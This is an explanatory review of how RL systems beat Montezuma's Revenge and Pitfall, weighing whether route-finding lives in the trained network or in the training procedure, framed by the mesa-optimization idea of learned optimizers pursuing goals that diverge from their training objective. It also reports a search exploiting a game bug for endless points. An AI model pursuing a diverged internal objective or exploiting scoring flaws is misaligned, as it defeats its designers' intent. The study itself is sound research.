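# Whether hard-exploration successes place planning in the agent or in the training algorithm

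## The two games and what counts as planning

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are platform games from the early 1980s for the Atari 2600 home console. In both, the player runs, jumps and climbs through a maze of single-screen rooms. AI researchers adopted them as tests of exploration because points are so rare that a program learning by trial and error finds almost none. Between 2018 and 2020, several systems outscored the average human player on one or both games. All of them added something to the usual learning network, such as a store of places already visited, a bonus for novelty or a recorded game to start from. It is still unclear whether the ability to find a route ended up in the trained network or stayed in those additions. The answer bears on a wider worry in AI safety, that training could produce a network that runs its own search in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it.

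### The games

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player steers an explorer called Panama Joe through an underground Aztec temple, collecting jewels and keys and dodging skulls, snakes, spiders, fire pits and vanishing floors. The Atari version has three levels of 24 rooms each, arranged as a pyramid, according to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016).

The first room is fairly typical of the rest. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the moves: Joe climbs down a ladder, jumps to a pole, jumps to a raised platform, climbs down a second ladder, walks left, jumps over an enemy and climbs another ladder to a golden key. Touching the enemy, a skull, kills Joe. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that walking off any of the platforms does too. The key earns the first points of the game. Joe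 then has to go back the way he came and use it on one of two doors.

In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) say that games of this kind may take hundreds of actions before the first positive reward. Hundreds of precise actions can then separate one reward from the next.

In Pitfall, which Activision published in 1982, Pitfall Harry has twenty minutes to find 32 treasures, worth 2,000 to 5,000 points each, in a jungle of 255 screens. He loses a life to quicksand, tar pits, fire, scorpions, cobras or crocodiles, and loses points when he falls down a hole or runs into a rolling log. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) reports that standard algorithms end up with Harry standing still or shuffling back and forth near the start, because nearly everything else loses points. The paper calls such rewards deceptive because the feedback points away from the goal. Rewards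 that merely come too seldom are sparse. Montezuma's Revenge is the standard example of a sparse game, and Pitfall is both sparse and deceptive.

The usual bar for "human level" is modest. In the tables of Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, the average human scores 4,753 on Montezuma's Revenge and about 6,463 on Pitfall, while random play scores 0 and −229. Researchers often normalize a raw score as (agent − random) / (human − random), which puts random play at 0% and the average human at 100%. On that scale, an agent that has learned to do nothing in Pitfall, and so scores 0 points, gets about 3%. Good players score far above the average. *First return then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) cites a human record of 1.2 million points on Montezuma's Revenge and gives the maximum possible score on Pitfall as 112,000.

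### Learning from reward, and why chance is not enough

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error, guided by a score. At each step the agent observes the state of the game and picks an action, and the game returns a new state and a reward, which may be zero or negative. An episode is one complete play, from the reset to a natural end such as the loss of the last life.

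The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, or a probability for each action. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the policy collects more reward.

A value function estimates future reward. The common version takes a state and an action and returns the expected total reward if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. The total is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, the reward for a key 300 steps away is multiplied by about 0.05. An agent with a good value function can choose the action with the highest value. Although that value is a forecast, the agent doesn't look ahead when it uses it to choose.

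All of that requires some reward to learn from. Until the agent finds one, it presses buttons more or less at random, and Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, work out how rarely this succeeds. To get the first key by luck, Joe has to get down a ladder, down the rope, down another ladder, over the skull and up a last ladder. The chance of completing the whole run is the product of the chances of completing each of the five stages. If each stage succeeded one time in ten, the run would succeed one time in 100,000. Their own figure for uniformly random play is about one reward in every half a million steps.

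In general, the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of precise actions the reward requires. Salimans and Chen illustrate this with a toy problem, a blind walk along a cliff, where at each position one action leads forward and the other over the edge. A random walker needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to get past N positions, which is about a thousand steps for ten positions and a billion for thirty.

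In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, A3C, a standard learning algorithm of the time, still scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after more than 200 million frames. At Salimans and Chen's rate, random play over that many frames should have found the key at least a hundred times, so never finding the key is probably not the whole problem. A learning agent soon stops playing randomly, and a few keys found by chance over millions of steps may be too few to change its policy. More experience has not solved the problem either. Ecoffet and colleagues mention conventional algorithms that trained on up to 22 billion frames and scored 2,500 or less.

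The training system can help by giving the agent an intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar states. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, an agent with this reward had seen 15 rooms after 50 million frames, while the same kind of agent without it had seen two.

### Memorized solutions and sticky actions

A player can beat many Atari games by replaying a fixed sequence of button presses. The emulator that researchers use, the Arcade Learning Environment, is deterministic, meaning every game starts in the same state and the same presses always lead to the same result. Once someone finds a good sequence, by any method, replaying it gives the same score every time, even if the player never looks at the screen. This is open-loop control, unlike closed-loop control, where each action depends on what the player observes.

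In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested a program of this kind called the Brute. It keeps a tree of the histories it has experienced, follows the best one so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. It does very badly at some games, but at Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, about twice the 673 of DQN, then the best-known neural-network learner.

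Their remedy was sticky actions, which give the emulator a 25% chance at every time step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. A route with twenty changes of button then has about one chance in 300 of running exactly on time, and an agent replaying a memorized sequence cannot detect that it has slipped out of step. The Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 at Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 at Space Invaders, where Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also give 148 for random play. The scores of DQN, which responds to the screen, changed little, from 673 to 687 at Space Invaders and from 3,501 to 3,123 at Asterix.

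An older precaution was to begin each test game with a random number of no-ops, steps on which the agent does nothing, often up to 30. This varies the starting state but leaves the rest of the game as deterministic as before. Machado and colleagues observe that methods like the Brute still do well with random no-ops. Salimans and Chen similarly found that no-ops did not significantly lower the score of a network they had trained on Montezuma's Revenge, whereas sticky actions wiped out most of it.

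This makes some famous results hard to compare. Agent57 was the first system to beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested it with up to 30 no-ops and no sticky actions, while Ecoffet and colleagues tested their final networks with sticky actions.

Sticky actions expose a player that ignores the screen and relies on memorized moves. But a player can still score well by reacting to the screen out of trained habit, without thinking ahead. A good score under sticky actions therefore rules out pure memorization but doesn't show whether the player plans.

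### Three things that "planning" can mean

One is search during training. A program tries thousands of routes through the first room, keeps the ones that got further and extends them. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced, does this with an archive of places reached. The program compares alternatives and chooses among them by their results, but it does so only during training.

A plan can also be the stored result of such a search. A list of button presses that fetches the key is a plan in the everyday sense. A network trained to follow the same route stores the plan better, since it can correct itself when a sticky action makes Joe jump late. Neither the list nor the network has to compare routes during play, because a separate, earlier search already did so.

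Decision-time planning is search that an agent runs anew each time it chooses an action. Suppose Joe is hanging on the rope. A planner would predict what happens if he drops now, waits for the skull to pass, or climbs back up, and would compare the predictions to choose. UCT, a tree-search method, works this way, and researchers have run it inside the Atari emulator, so that its predictions are exactly right. It still scores 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to a state space too large to explore effectively. Perfect predictions over a short range do not help when the reward lies beyond that range, and a system that succeeds at the game need not owe its success to looking ahead.

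A stored route and a freshly computed one can look the same from the outside, because Joe goes down the ladder, over the skull and up to the key either way. To tell them apart, researchers have to test the network by changing the situation it faces or examining its internal activity.

### Optimizers outside and inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms AI safety uses for this distinction. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A training process fits this definition because it searches through possible network weights for ones that do well. The paper calls the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the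 base objective. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is generally the expected total reward.

The base optimizer, they argue, may sometimes produce a network that also runs a search. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below", the counterpart of *meta*), and the criterion it uses in its search is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training, not one a programmer wrote down, and it can diverge from the base objective when conditions change. A hypothetical example is a network that plays Montezuma's Revenge by searching for ways to reach keys, which would work well for as long as keys brought points.

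On this account, whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so behaviour alone does not settle it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in very reliably but does not search for ways to do so. The person who designed it searched among possible tools for closing a bottle. A network that fetches the key every time could be like the cap, with the training process as its designer, in which case it would have no mesa-objective.

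This definition also counts planning algorithms as optimizers, so a search through an archive of game states may be an optimizer even if the network is not. A network can also carry out the search itself. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, whose designers built a tree search into the network's computation of values, and they suggest that a sufficiently expressive DQN agent might learn a similar algorithm without anyone building it in. They worry about systems that pursue coherent but unsafe goals, though they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

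There are three views of where the search took place in the systems that beat the two games. The first is that the training procedure did the searching and the finished network only performs what the search found. The second is that the network learned to explore, and outside parts only direct that ability. One such part is Agent57's meta-controller, which picks one policy from a family at the start of each episode. The third is that the network and the archive plan together, with the archive supplying a destination and the network finding the way to it.

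Ecoffet and colleagues, like Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, mostly wanted to know how an agent can find rewards that it would almost never reach by chance, and they present their results as answers to that exploration problem. The three views on mesa-optimization are partly constructed from those results, so it would be wrong to attribute them to these researchers.

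## The view that the training procedure does the searching: Go-Explore

Go-Explore fits the first view best because, in its original form, it finds routes without a neural network. A program saves places in the game, reloads them and presses buttons at random. Only after it has found a high-scoring route do the researchers train a network to follow that route in a noisier version of the game. This method beat Montezuma's Revenge, which suggests that the game doesn't require a network that searches.

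Lehman, Clune and Stanley announced Go-Explore in November 2018 in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, and Ecoffet and colleagues followed with a full paper in 2019. *Nature* published a revised version on 24 February 2021, according to UBC Computer Science's *Algorithm uses RL to break high score records on Atari games* (2021). The original method returns to saved places by reloading the simulator. The *Nature* paper also covers a variant in which a trained policy makes its own way back, which fits the third view better.

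### Two ways to lose a place

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to address two failures that they suspected in agents with intrinsic reward. One is detachment, in which an agent stops returning to areas it has only partly explored. The novelty bonus for a state shrinks with each visit and eventually runs out. Suppose an agent starts every game between two mazes. It happens to enter the west maze first and learns its way through half of it. Random variation then takes it into the east maze, which is also full of fresh bonuses, and it trains there until it has seen everything. By then the network has probably lost the way through the west maze, because neural networks tend to overwrite old skills when they train on something new. The bonuses along the old path are also gone, so nothing leads the agent back to the halfway point, and the rest of the west maze stays unexplored.

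Derailment happens when an agent would benefit from returning to a place but keeps failing to reach it. Learning agents usually explore by mixing in random actions, even along the part of a route they already know, and no single rate of random actions works well for both returning and exploring. Suppose the way to a promising ledge takes 100 actions and any wrong one is fatal. If 5% of the actions go wrong at random, the agent reaches the ledge in about 0.6% of its attempts. At 1%, it gets there 37% of the time, but then it makes only about one random move in the next hundred and finds very little new.

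Go-Explore deals with detachment by keeping an archive with a way back to each place the program has reached. It deals with derailment by returning without random actions and then exploring with random actions alone. In a simulator, the program can return by reloading a saved state, which never fails. Replaying the recorded button presses would also work in a deterministic game, but Lehman and colleagues report that reloading let the program solve the first level of Montezuma's Revenge 45 times faster.

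Detachment and derailment were hypotheses, and the most direct evidence for derailment comes from a simulated robot arm. In the *Nature* version, Ecoffet and colleagues had the arm put an object on a shelf, with a reward only at the end. A control agent received a novelty bonus for reaching the same cells that Go-Explore used. It found no reward in 2 billion frames, a hundred times as many as Go-Explore's exploration phase took. In all 20 control runs they analysed, the arm touched the object and closed both grippers around it at least once. In 18 of them, the grasp was at least ten times rarer than the touch, even though rare states earned the highest bonus. The control agent had therefore discovered the grasp but could not reliably repeat it, as derailment predicts.

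### The loop

The archive starts with one entry, the beginning of the game. Each entry stands for a cell, a group of similar states, and holds a saved simulator state, the list of actions that led there from the start, the score along the way and the length of the list. The program then repeats five steps:

1. Select a cell from the archive at random, with better odds for cells it has seen less often.
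2. Restore the simulator state saved for that cell.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, stopping early if the episode ends. Each action repeats the previous one with 95% probability, and otherwise the program draws a new one uniformly from the available controls.
4. Assign every frame along the way to a cell.
5. Add any new cells to the archive, and update old ones if the program has found a better way to reach them.

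Each action lasts four frames, so a full burst of 100 actions takes 400 frames, a little under seven seconds of play. Because of the 95% repetition, the program draws a new action only about once every twenty actions, and Joe keeps moving the same way for more than a second on average. If every action were drawn independently, he would mostly jitter in place.

The selection weight in step 1 is

W = 1/√(C_seen + 1)

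where C_seen is the number of bursts in which the program has visited the cell. A cell's chance of selection is its own weight divided by the sum of all the weights. W is 1 for a count of zero, 0.5 for a count of 3, 0.1 for 99 and 0.01 for 9,999. Imagine an archive with a thousand cells that the program has seen 9,999 times each, and one that it has seen three times. The old cells weigh 10 together and the newcomer 0.5, so the program picks the newcomer about once in 21 draws. A uniform choice would pick it once in 1,001. The weight never falls to zero, so the program can always return to an old region, however long it has spent elsewhere.

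In step 5, if a burst reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, the new route and its saved state replace the old ones. Other routes that ran through the old version of the cell stay as they were because, as Ecoffet and colleagues explain in the 2019 paper, a cell groups slightly different states together, and a jump that worked from one could miss from another.

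No part of the loop uses the screen to choose which buttons to press. Lehman and colleagues stress that exploration ran without a neural network or any other controller. The loop is still a search, and it is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. In the *Nature* version, Ecoffet and colleagues liken the archive to the frontier of a classical planning algorithm, which is the set of positions from which the planner can still extend its search. They liken a burst to expanding one of those positions.

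Go-Explore's long memory seems to distinguish it from planners that had failed on these games. UCT keeps no record of where it searched on earlier moves. Fractal Monte Carlo, another planner that runs inside the emulator, favours unfamiliar states and reached 5,600 points on Montezuma's Revenge. But it also starts over after each action, and Ecoffet and colleagues think this is a major reason it can circle among the same few states indefinitely.

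### Turning frames into cells

Go-Explore shrinks each Atari frame, originally 210 by 160 pixels in colour, until small differences disappear, so that similar frames share a cell. If every distinct frame had its own cell, the archive would fill with near-duplicates, such as Joe standing still while a skull rolls past. Shrinking the frames too far would put them all in one cell, and nothing would count as new.

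In 2019 the recipe was fixed. The program turned each frame into a grayscale image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness, settings that the researchers had found by trying many combinations. The *Nature* version chooses the width, the height and the number of gray levels for itself and revises them as the game goes on. It keeps a sample of up to 10,000 recent frames, tries different settings on the sample, and scores each setting by

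O = H / L, with H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n and L = √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Here n is the number of cells the setting produces, pᵢ is the share of frames that land in cell i, and T is a target number of cells. H is 1 when the frames spread evenly over the cells and falls towards 0 as they concentrate in one. L is 1 when n equals T and grows as n moves away from it. A setting that spread the frames evenly over 2T cells would have L = √2 and a score of about 0.71.

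The formula contains nothing about ladders, keys or treasure. Ecoffet and colleagues used the same procedure on every Atari game they tried, and it gave the search no information about the content of any game.

### Ten obstacles

Saving progress makes a large difference when a route has many obstacles. Suppose a route has ten obstacles in a row, and one burst of random actions gets past any of them with probability 1/100. A program that goes back to the start after each failure has to pass all ten in one attempt, which has probability (1/100)¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Even if every failed attempt took only one burst of 400 frames, 30 billion frames would allow 75 million attempts, and the chance of a single success would be below one in a trillion.

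With an archive, the program can save a new cell each time it gets past an obstacle. If it always reloads the newest cell, it needs an average of 100 bursts per obstacle and 1,000 for all ten, which is at most 400,000 frames.

If Go-Explore chooses among its cells uniformly, it wastes some bursts on obstacles it has already passed. With k cells in the archive, it picks the newest with probability 1/k, so a burst makes progress with probability 1/(100k) and the expected wait is 100k bursts. The waits for k = 1 to 10 add up to 100 × 55 = 5,500 bursts. Choosing cells by the weight W, which favours those with low counts, should take between 1,000 and 5,500 bursts.

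An archive lets the program resume from points it has already reached, so the total time it needs is the sum of the waiting times for each obstacle. Without one, it would have to pass all ten obstacles in a single run, and the chances of passing each would multiply. The program ends with a single list of actions that carries Joe past all ten, though it found each stretch separately, by luck.

The example assumes that the near and far sides of each obstacle fall in different cells. Otherwise, the program wouldn't record getting past the obstacle as progress. The example also assumes that a few seconds of random play will sometimes get past each obstacle. An obstacle that takes a billion bursts to pass would stop this version of Go-Explore, as it would any other method that relies on chance.

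### Scores of the search and of the network

In the *Nature* version, Ecoffet and colleagues ran the exploration phase 50 times on each game, for 2 billion frames a run. The best routes averaged 24,758 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,945 on Pitfall in the deterministic versions of the games.

They then trained networks to cope with sticky actions, a phase they call robustification. Each training run used ten routes from ten separate exploration runs and a modified version of Salimans and Chen's backward algorithm, which starts the agent near the end of a route and moves the start earlier as the agent succeeds. The search used 20 billion frames of play and the training another 10 billion, for a total of 30 billion per finished network. The finished network receives only the screen. It has no archive and cannot reload anything. Five such networks, each tested over 1,000 games with sticky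 actions, averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,954 on Pitfall.

A second set of experiments used cells designed by hand for each game. The exploration phase ran 100 times for 1 billion frames, and the scores are averages over ten finished networks. Training them took 10 billion frames for Montezuma's Revenge and 15 billion for Pitfall.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
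| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm tested with sticky actions | 11,618 | 0 |
| Routes from the search, cells from shrunken frames | 24,758 | 6,945 |
| Finished networks, cells from shrunken frames | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Finished networks, hand-made cells | over 1.7 million | 102,571 |

The press summary at Nature Asia matches these figures, reporting that Go-Explore scored four times the previous best on Montezuma's Revenge and beat the human average on Pitfall. Without hand-made cells, the margin on Pitfall is only about 8%. Exploring for 5 billion frames instead of 2 billion raised the average score of the routes found there to 7,875, but the networks trained on the earlier routes.

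Without a network choosing any of the actions, the search found routes that beat the average human score in all 55 Atari games that Ecoffet and colleagues tried. In 85.5% of the games, the routes also beat the best learning algorithms, although this comparison favors the search because the learning algorithms had to cope with noisy games.

Using only random button presses and a rule for keeping higher scores, the search found a little-known bug in Montezuma's Revenge. The bug lets a player stay in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. In the 2019 experiments, 57 of 100 exploration runs finished the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues filtered these routes out before training any networks.

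### The dispute over determinism

The November 2018 announcement drew many messages from readers, and much of the argument was about randomness. Lehman and colleagues had tested their networks only with random no-ops, not with sticky actions. The search had also run in a game with no randomness, using a save function that a human player doesn't have. It was debatable whether an algorithm that trained this way had solved the same problem as its competitors.

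On 3 December they replied that they had not known about the shift to sticky actions, and they ran their existing networks on the harder test. On 12 December they added results for networks trained with sticky actions from the start of robustification.

| Average score | No-ops only | Sticky actions, no practice | Sticky actions, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, shrunken frames | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
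| Montezuma's Revenge, hand-made cells | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Pitfall, hand-made cells | over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

The middle column shows that the networks kept between 15% and 55% of their scores when the controls began to stick, so they were not simply playing back a recording. They still lost a lot, but recovered most of the loss after training under the new conditions. That pattern fits a network that has learned by repetition how to respond to the situations it met in training. It is weaker evidence against planning than it may seem, because a planner that had never met sticky controls would also mispredict the effects of its actions.

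Lehman and colleagues conceded less about using a deterministic game for the search. They argued that most robots learn in simulators first, and that engineers can make a simulator deterministic. In their view, if the finished robot works reliably in a noisy world, it shouldn't matter that its training began without noise. They accepted that some problems have no simulator, and that they had not tested Go-Explore with randomness present throughout training. For Montezuma's Revenge played under that condition, they credited the record to Random Network Distillation, an algorithm that relies on a novelty bonus. They proposed separate benchmarks for problems with and without randomness throughout training.

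Ecoffet and colleagues later described a case in which the deterministic approach would go wrong. A robot has to cross a busy highway, with a bridge some distance away. A search with saved states can string together lucky dodges until it reaches the far side. Because this route is shorter than the bridge route, it replaces the bridge route in the archive, and no network can then learn to follow it reliably. In the *Nature* version, they say this kind of problem was not a major obstacle in their experiments.

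The dispute was about what counts as a fair solution, and the critics had a point, since the competing algorithms did not use saved states. But the dispute does little to weaken the view that the search took place in the training procedure, because critics who complain that Go-Explore found its routes with tools the player lacks are agreeing that the routes came from that procedure.

### Hand-made cells

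The hand-made cells are a more serious complication, because the researchers who designed them also contributed to the search, alongside the agent and the training algorithm. For Montezuma's Revenge, they defined a cell by Joe's position on a coarse grid, the room, the level, the keys he holds, and the rooms those keys came from. For Pitfall, they used position and room. Small programs extracted all this information from the screen. In both games, locating the player only required finding pixels with a red value of 228.

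For Montezuma's Revenge they also changed the selection weight to

0.1^(L − l) × (W + (2 − h)/10 + k)

where L is the highest level in the archive and l is the level of the cell. The number h counts the neighbouring cells to the left and right that are already in the archive, and k is 1 for the cell with the most keys at its location and 0 for the others. A cell one level behind the leader therefore gets a tenth of the weight it would otherwise have. In words, the formula tells the program to press on to the next level, hold on to keys and push at the edges of the known map. That is advice from people who understand the game.

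Hand-made cells greatly improved the search. In the 2019 experiments, the search took an average of 57.6 million frames to finish the first level with hand-made cells. With cells made from shrunken frames, it took 640 million, counting only the runs that finished. On Pitfall, the search with shrunken frames found about 22 of the 255 rooms and no reward, while with hand-made cells it visited every room and its best routes averaged 70,264 points. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the failure to rooms that look almost identical but call for different actions, which a cell made from a single picture cannot tell apart. The self-adjusting cells of the *Nature* version found treasure on Pitfall without hand-made cells, but the finished networks scored only about a fifteenth of what hand-made cells made possible.

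The designers deserve much of the credit for the largest scores, because they decided which differences between states were worth exploring. But the algorithm still had to do the searching. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an earlier agent that received novelty bonuses based on the same information about Montezuma's Revenge and scored 12,240. Go-Explore, which used an archive, averaged over 1.7 million. Other differences between the two systems must account for some of that gap, but it is hard to believe they account for most of it.

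The network did not get this knowledge directly either, because it never receives the cells. This caused trouble on Pitfall in 2019, when the researchers could not train reliable networks on the full routes, worth around 70,000 points. Training succeeded only after they cut the routes to roughly the first half of the game, which left them worth about 36,000. The full routes probably failed because the search always had the room number, while the network had to work out from memory which of several identical rooms it was in. The backward algorithm makes this harder by starting the agent partway through a route with no record of the earlier rooms. By the *Nature* version, the networks had caught up with the search, averaging 102,571 points.

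### Networks that outscore their routes

On Montezuma's Revenge, the trained network scored 43,791 and the search scored 24,758, which counts against the view that the network only performs what the search found. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because the search's score is an average over all the exploration runs, whereas a network with ten routes to learn from can succeed by mastering the best one.

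Other cases, in which networks outdid the routes they trained on, are harder to explain away. In 2019 the finished Pitfall networks averaged 59,494 points, while the best route any of them had trained on was worth 45,643. Lehman and colleagues report a network that reached 64,616 points in its best game after training on a route worth 22,505. On Montezuma's Revenge, the routes with hand-made cells stopped at the end of level 3, but the 2019 networks finished about 50 levels on average. One played for the equivalent of 28.7 hours and finished 1,441 levels.

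Go-Explore's long run through the levels of Montezuma's Revenge is less impressive than it sounds, because the levels after the third are nearly identical to level 3 except for the timing of hazards. A network that can reliably get through level 3 can therefore keep going. The run shows that the network adjusts to changes in timing, and well-trained reactions are enough for that.

Robustification is itself a form of trial and error, which partly explains the extra points. The backward algorithm rewards the network for points, whether or not it follows the route. Later rewards also count for less than earlier ones, so training favours a network that skips the route's dead ends. In the *Nature* version, the training system also let the agent continue past the end of a route for a random number of frames that could exceed a thousand, and in some episodes it had the agent play the whole game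 from the beginning. During this practice the agent could earn points that no archived route contained, and training would then reinforce the actions that earned them.

That is still search during training, but the base optimizer did it, rather than the archive, by adjusting the network's weights. A Go-Explore network therefore does more than reproduce what the archive found, though most of the evidence is consistent with the broader claim that the training procedure as a whole did the finding. The second phase could also lower the score. Of the eleven games on which Ecoffet and colleagues trained networks, the networks scored higher than the search in seven, matched it in one, and scored lower in three. On Gravitar the average fell from 13,385 to 7,588.

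The 2019 Pitfall result is the hardest to reconcile with the broader claim. The training routes averaged 8,304 of the 18,000 actions that the game's clock allows, so a trained network had more than half the game left when its route ran out, and it went on collecting treasure. Ecoffet and colleagues consider the gain too large to come from small improvements along the route and conclude that the networks generalize well beyond what they were shown. Some of what the networks did after the route ended must have been new. But jumping over a rolling log works the same way on a screen the network has never seen, and it requires no planning for the next screen.

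## Agents trained from demonstrations

Go-Explore trains its networks on routes that a search has already found, but a person can supply the route instead. In 2018, three teams exceeded the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge by training agents with recordings of human play. Because people had found the route before training began, these systems help show how much the network still had to learn.

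In the post that announced their method, Salimans and Chen separated exploration (finding a sequence of actions that leads to reward) from learning (remembering that sequence and adapting it to slightly different situations). They concluded that exploration is the harder problem in games like Montezuma's Revenge, and a demonstration removes most of that difficulty.

### Starting near the end

Salimans and Chen recorded a single game that scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. They were novices, but they used a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. Rewinding is much like reloading a saved state, so the demonstration was itself the product of a search, in which two people chose the moves instead of a random number generator.

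Their backward algorithm then trains a network as follows:

1. The training system sets a reset point near the end of the demonstration.
2. Each of 1,024 parallel copies of the game loads a saved state from the demonstration, at the reset point or slightly before it.
3. The system replays the short stretch of the demonstration that led up to that state, so that the network's memory holds what has just happened. The network does not train on this stretch.
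4. The agent plays on with its own actions. A standard learning algorithm, PPO, adjusts the weights to favour actions that brought more points.
5. The system counts how often the agent at least ties the demonstrator's score on the rest of the game. When that share reaches 20%, the system moves the reset point earlier.

Training ends when the reset point reaches the start of the game. The demonstration supplies starting points and a score to match, but the procedure doesn't reward the agent for pressing the same buttons as the demonstrator.

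Training for the first key starts with Joe right in front of it, where he needs a single jump. Later he begins halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope. Suppose again that each of the five stages in the room succeeds one time in ten. If the agent always starts at the first stage, it gets the key about once in 100,000 attempts. If it starts at the last stage, it gets the key once in ten attempts and can practise until it rarely fails. When it then starts one stage earlier, only that stage is new, so it needs about ten more attempts to succeed again. Learning all five stages this way takes about fifty attempts, plus the practice that makes each one reliable.

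The same reasoning applies to the blind cliff walk, where an agent without a demonstration needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps for N positions. An agent that works backward from the end of a demonstration needs on the order of N steps to learn the right move at each position, or N² in total. For thirty positions, that is about 900 steps instead of a billion, up to a constant factor. Salimans and Chen tested both methods on this toy problem and found the expected exponential and quadratic growth.

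Go-Explore's archive also reduces the exploration needed, but it does so by keeping the early part of a route and exploring onward from there. The backward algorithm has the agent learn the end of the route first and then work back to the beginning, so it requires someone to already know where the route ends.

The agent trained on about 50 billion frames over two weeks, using 128 graphics processors. It then scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes of play, 3,000 points more than the demonstration. Its average score fell to about 10,000 under sticky actions, which it had not trained with, and to 8,400 when random actions replaced just 1% of its own.

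Salimans and Chen got no real benefit from the demonstration unless they moved the starting point gradually backward. On Montezuma's Revenge, it had to move at the pace the agent learned rather than on a fixed timetable. Even then, some runs never converged. They had to carefully tune how random the agent's actions were, so that it could discover improvements but still finish a long game.

The researchers found no settings that worked for the whole demonstration on Gravitar or Pitfall, so a complete route through Pitfall was evidently not enough for training to succeed. They suspected that these games posed a harder vision problem, because they had struggled to play them from the shrunken screen that the network received.

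### Ten routes and a game from the beginning

Ecoffet and colleagues adapted the backward algorithm for Go-Explore's robustification phase. Salimans and Chen had worked from one demonstration because human play is hard to collect. Ecoffet and colleagues could rerun their search, so they ran it ten times. From each run they took the highest-scoring route that reached the end of an episode, choosing the shortest if several tied. At the start of each training episode, the system picks one of the ten routes at random and places the agent somewhere along it.

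They also added a "virtual" demonstration of length zero. When the system picks it, the agent plays the ordinary game from the beginning. This shows how well the network plays the whole game at any point in training, and it occasionally produced a network with a superhuman score before the reset point had reached the start of any of the ten routes. Full games take far longer than episodes that begin near the end of a route, so the system picks the virtual demonstration with probability

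(1/11) × (l_d / l_v)

where l_d is the average length of an episode that starts on a real route and l_v is the average length of one that starts from the beginning. If full games last twenty times as long, one episode in 220 starts from the beginning. Without this correction, full games would use up most of the training frames.

Unlike the original, this version also trains the network to copy. Of the 272 parallel actors, 16 replay the recorded routes instead of playing, and the network trains on what they replay with the loss

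−log π(a|s) × max(0, R − V(s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the network assigns to the recorded action a in state s, R is the discounted reward collected along the rest of the route, and V(s) is the reward that the network predicts it will collect from s. This part of the loss pushes the network towards the recorded action only when R is greater than V(s), with a weight equal to the difference. If R is 8, the weight is 5 when V(s) is 3 and zero when V(s) is 9.

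The last change was to rescale the rewards. Researchers often clip every Atari reward to +1 or −1 so that one set of training settings suits every game. In Pitfall, clipping would make the penalty for running into a log as large as the reward for a treasure. Ecoffet and colleagues instead multiplied all of a game's rewards by m = 10/μ, where μ is the average discounted future reward across every step of the ten routes. If μ were 2,000, a treasure worth 4,000 points would count as 20, and the penalty for a log would shrink in proportion. Because μ is calculated from routes the search has already found, the network doesn't have to learn the scale of the game's rewards.

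With this version, networks learned to play Pitfall from routes the search had found. Ecoffet and colleagues changed several things at once, including the source of the demonstrations, so it is hard to tell which change mattered most.

### Videos and example actions

Using saved states as demonstrations requires full control of the game. In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) instead used ordinary videos of people playing. A video shows where the player went but not which buttons the player pressed, and its colours, size and timing differ from those of the emulator.

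To handle these differences, the researchers trained a network to summarize each frame as a list of numbers. It learned by predicting how far apart in time two frames of a video were, and whether a sound belonged with a picture. Frames from the same point in the game tended to get similar summaries, whichever video they came from. The researchers placed a checkpoint every 16 frames along one video and gave the agent a reward of 0.5 each time the summary of its screen was close enough to that of the next checkpoint or the one after. The agent therefore received frequent rewards in a game that otherwise has almost none.

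The agent averaged 58,175 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 76,813 on Pitfall. Without the checkpoint rewards, the same learning algorithm scored no points in either game. Trained on the checkpoint rewards alone, without the game's score, the agent reached 37,233 and 54,912. The video was therefore enough to direct the agent along a high-scoring route, though the agent had to learn every button press through reinforcement learning. Aytar and colleagues observed that it refined the timing of its jumps over the enemy while following the expert's path.

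Their network also received the agent's distance from each of the next two checkpoints as input. If the network still receives this input after training, as their description implies, part of the demonstration remains outside the network and indicates during play whether the agent is on course.

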